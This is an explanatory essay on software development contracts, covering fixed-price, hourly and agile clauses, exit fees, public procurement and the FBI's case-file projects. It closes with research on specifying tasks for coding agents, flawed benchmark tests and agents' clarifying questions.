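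The same article reports a field study in which 35 vendors made fixed-price bids for one project. The researchers hired four to build the same software separately. They chose one mainly for its low price, two for a combination of price and competence, and one mainly for competence. The vendor chosen mainly for competence had a cost overrun of 15 percent, while the other three had overruns of 130 to 174 percent. The cheapest vendor also delivered the worst software, and the lower the bid, the more time the client spent on support and supervision.

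However, the most competent vendor charged more than seven times as much as the cheapest. An overrun of 174 percent raises a vendor's cost to less than three times its estimate, so the cheap vendors may still have spent much less than the expensive one charged. A client that needed only a rough version of the software might reasonably have preferred the cheapest vendor. With four projects, we also can't tell how much of the difference came from how the researchers chose the vendors and how much from the particular companies.

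The differences among the 35 bids help explain why low prices are risky. Vendors with relevant experience bid 60 percent more on average than those without it. Vendors involved early in working out the requirements bid 70 percent more than those who joined later. Part of the first difference came from small, young companies that bid low to win business, but a substantial gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Vendors who understood the job better seem to have expected more work.

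### How much a low bid matters

Jørgensen had far more data from vWorker, a website where clients hired programmers, mostly in low-wage countries. He analysed 111,487 projects that had more than one bidder and were worth at least $100. He counted 28 percent of them as failures, because either the client rated the project 3 or less out of 10 or the parties cancelled it after arbitration.

Among vendors with equally good records, choosing a bid 25 percent below the average increased the odds of failure by 9 percent, which would raise a failure rate of 28 percent to about 30 percent. The vendor's record mattered more. If the chosen vendor had failed on 15 percent of its earlier projects instead of 5 percent, the odds of failure rose by 33 percent, which would raise the same 28 percent rate to about 34 percent.

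Clients who cared most about price also tended to choose vendors with slightly worse records. Among vendors with the kind of record these clients typically accepted, 30 percent of projects failed, compared with 22 percent among the kind chosen by clients who cared least about price. Most of the harm from seeking a low price therefore seems to come from hiring a weaker vendor, and only a little from the vendor's optimism.

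The median fixed-price project on the site cost only $50 before Jørgensen removed the smallest ones. The results were similar for the largest 10 percent, but even the most expensive project cost $30,000. Clients who knew little about software may also have chosen low bids and managed their projects badly. To check this, Jørgensen added each client's record of failures to the calculation. That record helped to predict failure, but the effects of price and the vendor's record hardly changed.

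The biggest contrast on the site was between new and familiar vendors. Only 7 percent of projects with a single bidder failed, and that bidder had usually worked for the client before. In another analysis, of 785,325 small projects on an outsourcing marketplace, Jørgensen found that earlier collaboration and a vendor's low failure rate were most strongly linked to success. Some of this reflects good judgement about whom to rehire rather than a benefit of working together again, because clients don't return to vendors that disappoint them.

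Hourly contracts don't remove the problem of optimistic estimates. Jørgensen points out in *The Influence of Selection Bias on Effort Overruns in Software Development Projects* that a proposal is more likely to become a project when its estimate is too low. A company might approve a system estimated at 1,000 hours that it would have rejected at 1,500. If the work then takes 1,500 hours, a company on an hourly contract pays for the extra 500 itself.

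A contract can therefore affect a project directly, through the vendor's incentives, and indirectly, through the choice of vendor, as *Direct and indirect connections between type of contract and software project outcome* (Jørgensen, Mohagheghi and Grimstad, 2017) distinguishes. In another survey, software professionals described their last completed project. Fixed-price projects delivered less benefit to the client than others, as did projects where the client chose the vendor mainly for its low price. This is hard to reconcile with the higher quality at the Indian vendors, unless quality and benefit were measuring different things. Reliable software that meets an outdated specification could score well on quality but badly on benefit.

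A client that wants a fixed price can avoid some of the indirect harm. Jørgensen recommends choosing two or three vendors for their competence and asking only those for a price. He suggests judging competence by giving the best candidates the same small pilot project, because vendors choose their own references and tend to overrate themselves.

### Do agile projects do better?

Comparing agile with planned development raises the same selection problem as comparing contracts. Teams may choose agile because the requirements are unclear, which makes the project riskier from the start. They may also choose it because the client is willing to answer questions every week, which would help under any method. In surveys, a manager who believes in agile may also be more inclined to call an agile project a success.

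*Agile Software Development Practices and Success in Outsourced Projects* reduced the last problem by surveying both the sponsors and the developers of 60 outsourced projects. It also looked at individual practices rather than agile as a whole. Projects were more successful when the client and vendor made decisions together, and when developers used continuous integration (combining and testing their changes frequently). They were less successful when the team kept analysing the requirements throughout the project.

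The last finding is awkward for agile, since revising the requirements is central to it. But the project's trouble may have caused the extra analysis. If a clinic and its vendor still can't agree in month six on how the booking screen should work, they will do a lot of analysis because the project is in trouble. It is hard to distinguish such a project in the survey from one that got into trouble because the team never stopped analysing.

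*Outsourcing in Global Software Development* (2026) cites earlier research in which the choice of method had little or no effect on projects by globally distributed teams. This may be because some agile practices help and others hurt, which would hide their effects when all agile projects are compared with all planned ones. Or the method may matter less than the skill of the people using it. Either way, these studies give a client little reason to expect better software just because a vendor calls itself agile.

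### What can be said about cause

There is reasonable evidence that a fixed price changes what vendors do. A vendor has a clear reason to put its best people on fixed-price projects, where it pays for mistakes, and the quality scores fit that explanation. But the three studies of contract type share a researcher, and each covers a single Indian vendor, possibly the same one, so they are weaker evidence than three independent studies would be.

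Even if the staffing explanation is right, software might not improve if every client switched to a fixed price. Suppose a vendor has ten strong programmers and ten weak ones, and puts all the strong ones on fixed-price projects. A client that switches from hourly payment to a fixed price may get better programmers, but another client will get worse ones. If all the clients switch, the vendor still has only ten strong programmers. Quality would improve overall only if fixed prices also led the vendor to train its staff better or manage them more carefully.

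Assigning contracts at random would be the surest way to remove the selection problem. In *A field experiment on trialsourcing and the effect of contract types*, Jørgensen and Grov (2021) studied the question among freelancers with good ratings from earlier clients. They invited 57 to a two-hour trial task, and 36 completed it. An experiment this small can detect only large effects, and only among people who have already passed a test. A bank is unlikely to choose at random how to pay for its main accounting system, so for large projects researchers will probably have to keep comparing contracts that the parties chose for themselves.

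## How do agile contracts set limits when the features are not fixed?

Agile contracts leave some or all of the features open and set limits through the budget, the end date and the client's choice of whether to buy another round of work. A client can decide these things even if it can't say exactly what software it wants. *Contracting for Agile Software Development Efforts* (2018) points out that the Agile Manifesto's preference for collaboration over contract negotiation doesn't help anyone draft such a contract. Lawyers still have to protect their client in case the collaboration fails.

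### Fixed price, open features

In *Four Variables*, a chapter of *Extreme Programming Explained*, Kent Beck describes a project by its cost, time, quality and scope. He argues that clients and managers can set any three, and the team then determines the fourth. According to *Business Contracts*, a chapter of the companion book *Planning Extreme Programming*, the typical outsourcing contract fixes scope, time and cost, so only quality can vary.

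An optional-scope contract fixes price, time and quality, and leaves the features open. Beck and Cleal (2011), in *Contratos de Alcance Opcional*, the Spanish version of their proposal, write that a request for a fixed price fills programmers with greed and fear. A vendor that knows the field can earn far more than it would at any daily rate, but a fixed-price contract can also go badly wrong. They argue that optional scope lets clients get what they want at the end of the project, after they have learned something, instead of what they wanted at the beginning.

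Bergh's *Extreme Contract*, a discussion page on a programmers' wiki, includes a sample contract by Beck and Martin Fowler that sets the price and end date before anyone chooses the features. The client pays $320,000 for eight programmers for two months, and the two sides renegotiate the scope every two weeks.

This resembles the level-of-effort contract in the federal rules, except that whatever the team delivers must meet a fixed quality standard. The parties have to define that standard, and the Business Agility Institute suggests measures such as the rate at which the team introduces defects. For clients who insist on a conventional fixed-price contract, Beck's *XP at Work* offers a compromise with a fixed price, a fixed date and "roughly fixed scope". In *Scope Management 101*, Beck later repeated the advice to fix quality and negotiate scope continuously, but he called this "the theory".

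One problem is that the vendor earns the same $320,000 for six features as for ten. The client may see after two weeks that the work is slow, but it has already committed to two months.

### A price for each iteration

A client that pays a fixed price per iteration can commit to one iteration at a time. *Mutual Benefit Contracts* (2008) gives the example of a six-month job that the vendor delivers in monthly stages, each for a fixed price. The client risks only a sixth of the cost at a time, and either side can leave at the end of a month. Clients fairly often order more stages than they first agreed to, which helps make up for the occasional client who leaves.

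The vendor has to earn each new iteration, so it has a reason to deliver something useful in the current one. Olken explains a model in which the prospect of future work keeps a vendor honest in the same way. The incentive weakens in the last iteration or two, when the vendor has little future work left to lose.

The client is also less free to leave if it doesn't own the code, or if nobody outside the vendor's team can understand the code, because a new vendor may then have to start again.

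A price per iteration doesn't limit the number of iterations. A client might plan ten iterations at $40,000 each, for a total of $400,000, then approve five more that each seem reasonable alone and spend $600,000. The law firm Mintz (2021) therefore expects this pricing to make the total cost more predictable only if the client has an experienced person to manage the number and scope of the iterations.

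### Hourly payment with a ceiling

Stevens compares ten contract forms for agile projects and notes that clients who pay by the hour often cap the total price. PA Consulting's *Agile projects need agile contracts* warns that without a cap, the client may have to keep paying as the work overruns.

In the earlier example of a capped contract, the vendor had to finish the job and lost $60 on every hour beyond the cap. When the parties haven't agreed on the features, there is no defined job to finish, so the work stops when the money runs out, as Kelly explains in *Selling scopeless contracts*. The ceiling protects the client's budget in both cases, but the client can demand that the vendor complete the features only if the two have agreed on a list. A contract with a ceiling and a vague list should therefore state what happens when the money runs out.

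Kelly thinks a limit on money also gives both sides a reason to cut unnecessary work. Removing a feature from a fixed-scope contract means changing the contract and perhaps losing face, so people seldom do it until the project is in trouble. If only the money is fixed, dropping one feature frees money for another. Kelly assumes the team delivers something regularly. If it doesn't, the client could reach the limit with nothing usable.

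The supplier Torchbox says in *Agile contracts vs fixed price contracts* that it uses capped hourly contracts for almost all its projects. During four months of work for the UK's Department for International Trade, it changed the scope several times, which it says was vital because the Brexit timetable kept moving. It says these contracts are the most common way for the UK government to commission digital projects, although a supplier's impression is weak evidence. Torchbox admits that buying time can still feel risky, because the client doesn't know at the start which features it will get.

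### Free changes and an early exit

Milne (2013) explains in *Agile Contracts* that Jeff Sutherland, one of the creators of the widely used agile method Scrum, started from a standard fixed-price contract and added clauses that let the client exchange features and end the contract early. *Change for Free* traces these two ideas to a class he taught in the Netherlands in 2006. He gave a conference talk in 2008 called "Money for Nothing and Your Change for Free".

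Scrum Inc., Sutherland's company, has published a version with three main rules:

- The client can end the contract after any sprint if it pays 20 percent of the remaining contract value.
- The client can add a feature between sprints at no extra cost if it removes work of equal size.
- The client must take part throughout the project. If it stops, or if the two sides can't agree on an estimate, the contract reverts to hourly billing.

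Agile teams often estimate a feature's size in relative points rather than hours. In an example from *Change for Free*, a client asks for a laser-guided system worth 50 points and gives up 50 points of low-priority features. The client can change which features it gets, but not the total amount of work. *Change for Free* notes that these swaps become unwieldy when one team serves several clients, because each client's request affects everyone's schedule.

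Under the Scrum Inc. clauses, the vendor commits to delivering 80 percent of the scope by the agreed date, to a jointly defined quality standard. Sutherland would make the vendor bear the risk of late delivery. Jens Ostergaard, who also contributed to the clauses, would be more cautious with a new company and share the risk.

### What it costs to stop early

Suppose a client and a vendor agree on up to ten iterations at $40,000 each, with a ceiling of $400,000. After seven iterations, the client has paid $280,000 and has the features it cares about most, so it stops. A fee of 20 percent of the unspent $120,000 adds $24,000. The client pays $304,000, which is $96,000 less than the ceiling.

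The table assumes that each iteration takes 500 hours and that an hour costs the vendor $60, as in the earlier examples.

| Outcome | Client pays | Vendor's cost | Vendor earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten iterations | $400,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| Stop after seven, no fee | $280,000 | $210,000 | $70,000 |
| Stop after seven, 20% fee | $304,000 | $210,000 | $94,000 |

The fee makes up for most of the vendor's lost profit, and the vendor now has 1,500 hours to sell to someone else. But if it has no other client, each iteration the team spends idle costs it $30,000, which is more than the fee. *Money for Nothing* defends the fee by arguing that the vendor needs time to line up new business. *The end is nigh in agile*, an article by the law firm Ashfords, argues that the vendor needs less protection because the client pays the vendor's costs with each iteration delivered. Those payments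 cover only finished work, so the vendor still has to pay for an idle team itself.

The fee also affects when the client should stop. An eighth iteration would cost $40,000 but reduce the fee from $24,000 to $16,000, so the client would pay only $32,000 more overall. Suppose its features are worth $35,000 to the client. Without the fee, the client would refuse to pay $40,000 for them, even though the vendor could build them for $30,000. The fee makes it worthwhile for the client to continue, and both sides gain. A fee close to the vendor's profit margin therefore discourages the client from stopping too soon.

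Paying a fee to leave early is a much worse deal for a client that has chosen the wrong vendor. If the client finds this out after the first iteration, it owes 20 percent of $360,000, or $72,000, on top of the $40,000 it has paid. A client can reduce this risk by asking for the right to leave without a fee after one or two trial iterations, and also if the vendor's work is bad.

Scrum Inc. and Sutherland both set the early termination fee at 20 percent of the remaining contract value, while Milne describes it as based on the profit the vendor would have expected from the remaining work. The two amounts are equal if the vendor's margin is 20 percent. If the client stopped after seven iterations, with $120,000 left on the contract, a vendor with a 10 percent margin would lose $12,000 of profit but receive $24,000 under the 20 percent formula, so it would earn more than if the client had stayed.

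Sutherland claims that the early exit can raise an agile vendor's margin from 15–20 percent to 50–80 percent, but this is possible only if the client leaves very early. For a vendor whose normal margin is 20 percent, the margin on the shortened contract is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8f), where f is the share of the work the client has bought. If the client stops after seven of ten iterations, the margin is 26 percent. It reaches 50 percent if the client stops after a quarter of the work, and 80 percent if the client stops after a sixteenth.

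*Melinda asks this question* (2014) describes an exit of this kind from a $10 million contract. The client is satisfied after a fifth of the work, so it pays $2 million for that work and a $1.6 million fee to leave. If the vendor's normal margin is 20 percent, it would earn $2 million on revenue of $3.6 million, a margin of 56 percent. The client saves $6.4 million, so it may well be happy to pay the fee. But a client that planned to spend $10 million will seldom be satisfied with $2 million of work. A very fast team could also earn more by finishing fixed-price work in fewer hours, but that profit doesn't depend on the exit fee.

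### What clients and vendors sign

These forms get much more attention in articles about agile than they seem to in practice. For *Insights on Agile Contracting*, de Brock, Tsilionis and Mogilnijs reviewed 28 papers and interviewed eight practitioners. The table shows how many papers and practitioners mentioned each of the main types of contract.

| Type of contract | Papers (of 28) | Practitioners (of 8) |
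|---|---|---|
| Time and materials | 15 | 8 |
| Fixed price, scope and deadline | 15 | 5 |
| Fixed price per sprint | 6 | 1 |
| Fixed price and deadline, open scope | 5 | 1 |

The table counts mentions rather than contracts, and a paper may mention a contract type only to criticise it. Eight people are also too few to represent the industry. Still, all eight mentioned ordinary hourly payment, and only one mentioned a price per sprint, which the papers often praise. Zijdemans similarly observes, in a Leiden University thesis on agile contracting, that agile projects use contract types that existed before Scrum.

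An "agile contract" may therefore be an ordinary hourly contract with an agile team. *Contracts*, Arbogast's chapter in a book by Larman and Vodde, lists Valtech and ThoughtWorks among the software companies that have used agile contracts for years. But in an experience report published by the Agile Alliance, a ThoughtWorks employee of more than 12 years writes that the company had always worked by the hour, and that many of her colleagues believed fixed bids went against agile principles. Optional scope seems to have spread even less. When a contributor to *Extreme Contract* asked an Extreme Programming discussion group about it, only a couple of people had managed to sign anything similar.

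Hoda, Noble and Marshall studied how agile practitioners in India dealt with clients who wanted conventional contracts in *Negotiating Contracts for Agile Projects* (2009). The practitioners tried to change the clients' minds or offered them several ways of working. In the worst case, they worked in an agile way without telling the client. A vendor that does this can still test its code often and find its own mistakes early, but a client that doesn't know about the iterations can't use them to change what it asks for, so it misses much of the benefit.

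### Budgets that need a promised result

A clinic's board is more likely to approve $400,000 for a system that books appointments than for ten iterations on features that haven't been chosen yet. According to the ThoughtWorks report, several clients began asking for fixed bids after the 2008 financial crisis. Four of the eight practitioners that de Brock and colleagues interviewed complained of clients who demanded a fixed price, scope or deadline. SCL's *The Art of the Agile Deal*, by a lawyer who negotiates such contracts, calls the supplier's need for flexibility and the client's need for certainty "apparently irreconcilable".

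They are easier to reconcile if the client promises its board less. Suppose the clinic can't do without booking, cancellations and reminders, and the vendor expects these to take five iterations. The contract can fix those three features, with an acceptance test for each, and leave the other five iterations open. The Scrum Inc. clauses guarantee 80 percent of the scope for a similar purpose. De Brock and colleagues recommend dividing the system into independently useful modules, such as the software for one department's task. The vendor can bill for each module, and the client can use what it has paid for even if it never orders the next one.

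This arrangement doesn't work if a partial system is nearly worthless. A clinic that stops after seven of ten iterations may have a usable booking system that lacks a few conveniences. A company that is seven tenths of the way through replacing its payroll system still has to run the old one, so the right to stop early is of little use to it. It needs a vendor that promises to finish. It may be able to write a better specification than the clinic, because the old system shows much of what the new one has to do.

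O'Brien points out in *Agile Contracts* that a buyer who is free to steer the project is also ultimately accountable for its business results. A manager who would have to explain a disappointing system to the board may therefore prefer a contract that makes the vendor responsible, even if it makes that outcome more likely.

### Points and velocity

Agile teams often track how many points they finish in each iteration, a number called their velocity. Points are useful for planning, but contracts that use them give the vendor a reason to inflate its estimates. Suppose a team finishes 40 points per iteration and each point costs the client $1,000. The client wants to add a feature that should count as 20 points, but the vendor estimates it at 30. The client then has to give up 30 points of other work in exchange, so it loses $10,000 worth of features without being billed for them. Finishing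 the inflated feature also makes the team's velocity appear to rise. If the client pays by the point, the vendor instead earns an extra $10,000, and Milne warns that pricing by the point invites gaming.

The Scrum Inc. clauses require both sides to agree on every estimate, and the contract reverts to hourly billing if they can't. This protects an honest vendor from a client that insists every new feature is tiny. But it also lets a vendor that is behind schedule escape its fixed price by refusing to agree on a few estimates. The parties could prevent this by naming an independent person to settle disputed estimates.

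Limits on money and duration don't depend on points. A client that pays $40,000 per iteration can ignore the velocity and judge whether the latest working software was worth $40,000. Ashfords warns that a vendor might build minor features first to make it harder for the client to leave before the important ones are ready, but thinks this would seldom succeed because a client that follows the work closely would notice.

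### The client's time

The Scrum Inc. clauses require the client to rank features by value, answer questions at planning meetings, help define when each feature is finished, and attend every review. If one of the clinic's employees spends 20 hours a week on this for ten three-week iterations, at $60 an hour, it costs the clinic $36,000, or 9 percent on top of the vendor's $400,000. The employee who understands the appointments best is probably also the hardest to spare.

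Clients often don't find the time to take part. Five of the eight practitioners in de Brock and colleagues' study reported a lack of client communication and involvement. *Adapt and Overcome* (Meckenstock and Wallmichrath) also lists low customer involvement among the main obstacles to delivering useful software. *Self-Organizing Agile Teams* (Hoda, 2021), a study of 58 agile practitioners in New Zealand and India, identified customer involvement and senior management support as the two critical factors in whether a team could organise its own work. These studies consistently find that agile teams have trouble without client involvement, but none measures how much client time a project needs.

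Flexible contracts may need more of this attention than others. *Aligning flexibility with uncertainty in software development arrangements through a contractual typology* (Lichtenstein, Finkelstein and Wyss, 2018) returns to the European bank's 270 contracts and finds that the more flexible ones had more coordination and less control. But the bank used flexible contracts for its more uncertain work, so the flexibility may not have caused the extra coordination.

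De Brock and colleagues advise vendors to write the availability of the client's experts into the contract. They also suggest sending developers to work at the client's office, so that the experts can answer questions at their own desks as they come up. This saves time on meetings, but someone at the client still has to make the decisions, and sending developers is expensive if the vendor is on another continent.

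Before signing, a client should be honest with itself about how involved it will be. The *Agile Adoption Process Framework*, a checklist for organisations considering agile, asks whether the client's representative is immediately accessible to the team, and whether the client believes it should do little more than check on the project's status and approve the final result. A client that answers yes to the second question should be especially careful with the Scrum Inc. clauses, because if it stops attending meetings, it goes back to paying by the hour just when it is supervising the vendor least.

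### Public-sector rules

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) limits hourly contracts, and some US agencies also generally prefer fixed prices. CGI (2023), an IT vendor, quotes Department of Energy guidance that a firm fixed price is generally "the most preferred", although the department also considers variations such as a fixed price for a level of effort. Agencies can follow this preference and still leave the features open by setting a price per sprint, as in the US Digital Service's sample contract. CGI argues that the emphasis on fixed prices has led to inefficient purchasing habits, but as a vendor it has an interest in contracts that place less of the risk on vendors.

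18F, a software office within the General Services Administration, recommended hourly contracts with a ceiling for custom software. Law Insider's *18F’s Agile Software Development Solicitation* reports that an agile solicitation can be about a dozen pages long and take less than a day to write, while agencies often spend months or years on conventional ones.

The General Services Administration closed 18F in March 2025. The following month, a presidential order called for a much shorter FAR, and agencies then began adopting new text part by part. Agencies and vendors therefore need to check which version applies to their contract before relying on older guidance about hourly work.

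A public agency may also find it harder than a company to use its right to end a contract. According to TechFAR Hub, when the Department of Health and Human Services moved to agile purchasing, it had to transfer data from an old system, rely on temporary contracts during bid protests and minimize downtime when a new vendor took over. An agency that can end its contract after any sprint may still need many months to replace the vendor.

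### The FBI's case files

Flexible payment can also fail badly, as it did when the FBI first tried to replace its paper-based case files. The vendor of the new system, the Virtual Case File, had a cost-plus-award-fee contract, in which the fee depended on its performance. The requirements kept changing, and the Justice Department's Inspector General criticised the FBI for using a contract without firm milestones or penalties for missing them. The FBI abandoned the system in 2005 after spending about $170 million.

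Its successor, Sentinel, also began under a cost-plus-award-fee contract, this time planned for delivery in four phases. By 2010 the project was late, had used most of its budget, and had delivered two of the four phases. The FBI then took over the work, using agile methods and a much smaller team that still included some contractors, and put Sentinel into service in 2012.

The FBI's two projects show that a client can waste a great deal of money even under a contract that allows for changing requirements. The FBI spent about $170 million before it gave up on the Virtual Case File, whereas the client in the iteration example had to decide after every $40,000 whether to continue. Sentinel does not prove that agile works, although advocates often cite it as proof, because the FBI changed the management, the size of the team and the method at the same time, and the new team could build on what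 the contractor had delivered. The projects also cannot show whether a fixed price would have done better, because neither vendor had one.

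## How well can the work given to coding agents be specified in advance?

A company has to describe what it wants to a coding agent, as a client does to a vendor. The reasons Brooks and others gave for incomplete specifications mostly concern the client and its business, so they apply whoever writes the code. The agent may also have less information than a vendor, which can send an analyst to watch the client's receptionists for a week. An agent usually has only the written request, any existing code and the answers to its questions.

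The effect of a poor description is easier to measure with agents than with vendors, because researchers can give an agent the same task twice, with and without a particular requirement, and run the same tests on both results. They usually use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with tests that determine whether each solution counts as correct. These tests work like the acceptance tests in a contract, and they are often the most precise description available of what the software should do.

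### Tests that reject correct work

SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, consists of problems that the developers of 12 open-source Python projects had already fixed. An agent receives the original problem report and the code as it was before the fix. It never sees the tests, which check that the problem is gone and that everything else still works.

Some of the reports were vague, and some of the tests rejected correct fixes. In 2024, OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers per problem, and kept the best 500 as a new benchmark called SWE-bench Verified. It stopped using that benchmark in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a second review, in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least 59.4 percent of the 138 had tests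 that rejected correct solutions.

That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the full 500. The rate among the other 362 is probably lower, because OpenAI picked problems its model struggled with. But three experts had already approved each of the 82.

A test can wrongly require something the task never mentioned. Suppose a clinic asks for a search that finds the earliest appointment with any doctor. The developer who first wrote it named the function `find_earliest`, and the test calls it by that name. An agent that writes an equally good function called `next_free` fails the test. Or the developer may have changed the reminder emails at the same time, and the test checks those too, though the clinic asked only for the search.

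A test can also miss something the task did mention. A test that only tries days when some doctor is free will accept a search that crashes when every doctor is fully booked. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) cites two earlier studies of apparent successes on SWE-bench. In a large share of these successes, the tests were too weak to reject a wrong solution or the agent had access to the answer. Success rates fell by more than half once the researchers excluded these cases.

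OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The audit covered the 731 public tasks, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, so the estimate amounts to roughly 220 tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes a lower estimate from someone who checked the whole set and judged 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable. Some of the tests required the exact class names the original developers had chosen.

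An agent can pass such a test if its model memorized the original code during training. OpenAI found that all the leading models it tested could reproduce human-written fixes from SWE-bench Verified, which come from public projects that AI companies often use for training. A high score may therefore be partly due to memorization.

The tests in these audits came from developers who already had a solution and had no reason to make the tests fair to someone who would solve the problem differently, so the audits don't show that tests make bad specifications in general. A client and vendor who agree on acceptance tests before the work starts have no finished code whose names they could accidentally copy into the tests. The more worrying finding for them is that expert reviewers missed so many faults. Kalnins and Mayer distinguished the problem of estimating a job's cost from that of measuring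 its quality, and a client with a faulty test may wrongly believe it has solved the problem of measuring quality.

### What agents lose when requirements are missing

The largest fall in success comes from an experiment with short programming problems. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) took 750 clear problems and made three vague versions of each. One left out the goal, another left out technical conditions, and the third replaced a precise term with a vague one such as "clean up". GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote correct code for 89 percent of the clear problems but only 9 percent of the vague ones. It did worst on the versions with a replaced term, at 7 percent.

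The researchers kept only vague versions that nobody could solve without making an assumption, so a steep fall was almost certain. Real requests usually leave more clues. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) used an AI model to rewrite the reports from SWE-bench Verified, leaving out one to three kinds of information, but the agent could still study the existing code. On 700 of these underspecified tasks, a mid-sized open model solved 23.7 percent, compared with 43.8 percent with the full reports. The flawed tests that OpenAI found lower both figures, but they can't easily explain the difference.

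The researchers then estimated how much each kind of information contributed to success, using Shapley values, which divide credit for a result among its causes. Details of the error, such as the message a program prints when it crashes, contributed most, with a score of 0.183. Guidance on how to make the change scored 0.098, and a description of the correct behaviour scored 0.057. The margins of error overlapped, so this ranking is tentative.

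Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that the information people leave out most often isn't necessarily the information that matters most. That conclusion is shaky because their paper gives inconsistent figures for what people leave out. In the text, 65 percent of the most underspecified reports lack the expected behaviour and 33 percent lack error information, but a table reverses the two figures. If the table is right, error information is both the most valuable and the most often missing.

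An error message probably helps because it shows the agent where to look. This fits what Al-Haque and Johnson found in a much larger set of 45,769 tasks. An open model solved half of the tasks every time it tried and a third of them never. Given one task the model had solved and one it hadn't, their prediction method would pick the solved one about 86 percent of the time. The best predictors were how scattered the necessary changes were and how large the project was. The wording of the request mattered visibly only for tasks of medium difficulty.

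The study measured wording through features such as unclear pronouns and long sentences, not what a request leaves out. "Delete the old records" is short and grammatical, but it doesn't specify how old a record has to be. A client also can't use the study's best predictor, how scattered the changes are, to estimate the cost of a job, because nobody knows that until someone has made the changes.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most realistic evidence for complete programs. Its 100 tasks were built from real jobs on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, and each job had paid at least $4,000. An AI model given the full requirements played the client, and the same model, in a separate role, checked each answer before it reached the coding agent. The coding agent could ask unlimited questions, but only before it started coding. It passed a task only if its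 software passed every acceptance test.

The nine models tested passed between 39 and 67 percent of the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first, but it had helped write the requirements, tests and reference solutions, which may have given it an advantage. Its lead over Claude Opus 5, which passed 63 percent, was well within the margin of error.

Two of the cheaper models also did the tasks without asking any questions, and again with the full requirements from the start. The table shows their results beside those of Vijayvargiya and colleagues, who had different models write the questions for the same coding agent on 250 of their tasks.

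| Study and model asking the questions | Solved without asking | Solved after asking | Solved with the full description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upwork jobs, GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| Upwork jobs, GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| Problem reports, GPT-5 nano | 22% | 30% | 42% |
| Problem reports, GPT-5 | 22% | 36% | 42% |

Missing requirements hurt more in the Upwork jobs, where the agent had to build most of the behaviour itself and had less existing code to learn from. Asking questions helped in every case. In the Upwork jobs, it closed between 52 and 62 percent of the performance gap between working without answers and working with full requirements. But at least a quarter of the tasks still failed when the agent had the full requirements.

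### Whether agents ask the right questions

In all of these experiments, the researchers told or invited the agents to ask questions. The results therefore show how well agents ask when prompted to, not how often they would stop to ask on their own.

Coding agents ask many questions when they are allowed to. *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave six models short requests for 480 programs, each based on a real open-source project. The requests averaged 276 tokens, while the full requirements averaged 6,764. Agents could ask a simulated client up to 16 questions, and on average the models asked between 11 and 15. Between 20 and 29 percent of the questions matched nothing in the client's notes. The agents recovered 44 to 74 percent of the hidden requirements.

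A limit of 16 questions might explain some of what they missed, but the agents in the Upwork experiment had no limit and still stopped asking too soon. When they decided they were ready to code, the client had fully explained only 34 to 54 percent of the requirements missing from the original request. The agents could work out some of the others from the files they had. But an agent that doesn't know refunds need a manager's approval can't tell that it should have asked about approval.

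Some questions are useless because the client can't answer them. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted a question as answerable if the information it asked for was missing from the shortened report but present in the full one. Only 37 percent of GPT-5's questions were answerable. When one user complained of extra spaces in a PDF, GPT-5 asked the user to find out whether they came from "TeX glue", an internal detail of the typesetting program. A small model that the researchers had trained to ask better questions requested a screenshot of the correct and incorrect output.

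That small model asked an average of 3.0 questions per task, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5. The coding agent solved 92 of the 250 tasks (36.8 percent) with the small model's questions and 89 with GPT-5's. The difference of three tasks could easily be chance, but the user had far fewer questions to answer. When the researchers left out the part of the training that rewarded answerable questions, the success rate dropped to 24.4 percent, barely better than asking no questions. They think unanswerable questions clutter the material the agent works from.

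The software around the model matters too. In ClarEval's longer conversations, GPT5-Coder recovered 95 percent of the missing technical conditions, while the coding tool Aider recovered 40 percent with GPT-5 as its model. A company can't assume that a product will ask sensible questions just because another product based on a similar model does.

### From answers to working software

An agent can find out what a program should do and still fail to build it correctly. In Peng and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 recovered 74 percent of the hidden requirements and Claude Opus 4.8 recovered 70 percent, but GPT-5.5's programs passed slightly fewer of the test cases. The best result was 38.2 percent of the cases passed. Depending on the model, only 1 to 13 of the 480 programs passed all their tests.

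More questions didn't reliably help. With one model, GLM-5.1, the researchers changed the limit on a set of 50 smaller projects:

| Questions allowed | Hidden requirements recovered | Test cases passed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 58% | 23% |
| 16 | 64% | 37% |
| 24 | 71% | 34% |

The last eight questions gave the agent more information but did not improve the software. Peng and colleagues suggest that the agent had trouble fitting the extra answers into its work.

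Changing how the agent received the information helped much more. In the standard version, the agent could ask the client for examples of inputs and correct outputs. In another version, it also got these examples as files that it could run against its own program. The share of test cases passed rose from 37.4 to 61.8 percent, even though the agent recovered slightly fewer requirements. A sentence that a programmer might misread is much more useful when the agent can run a check and see its mistake.

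This experiment used a single model and small projects, so the size of the gain may not hold elsewhere. Still, it suggests that a client with a spare hour might do better to write ten worked examples than to answer another round of questions. For the clinic, one example could list three doctors' diaries and the appointment the search should offer first.

On the Upwork tasks, GPT-6 Astra met 88.5 percent of the requirements but passed only 67 percent of the tasks, because a task had about five requirements and the software had to meet them all. It would have passed only about 54 percent if its errors had been independent, but they tended to fall in the same tasks. Some errors came from misunderstanding. Even when the client had fully explained a requirement, the models described it wrongly 3 to 6 percent of the time and incompletely 2 to 15 percent of the time.

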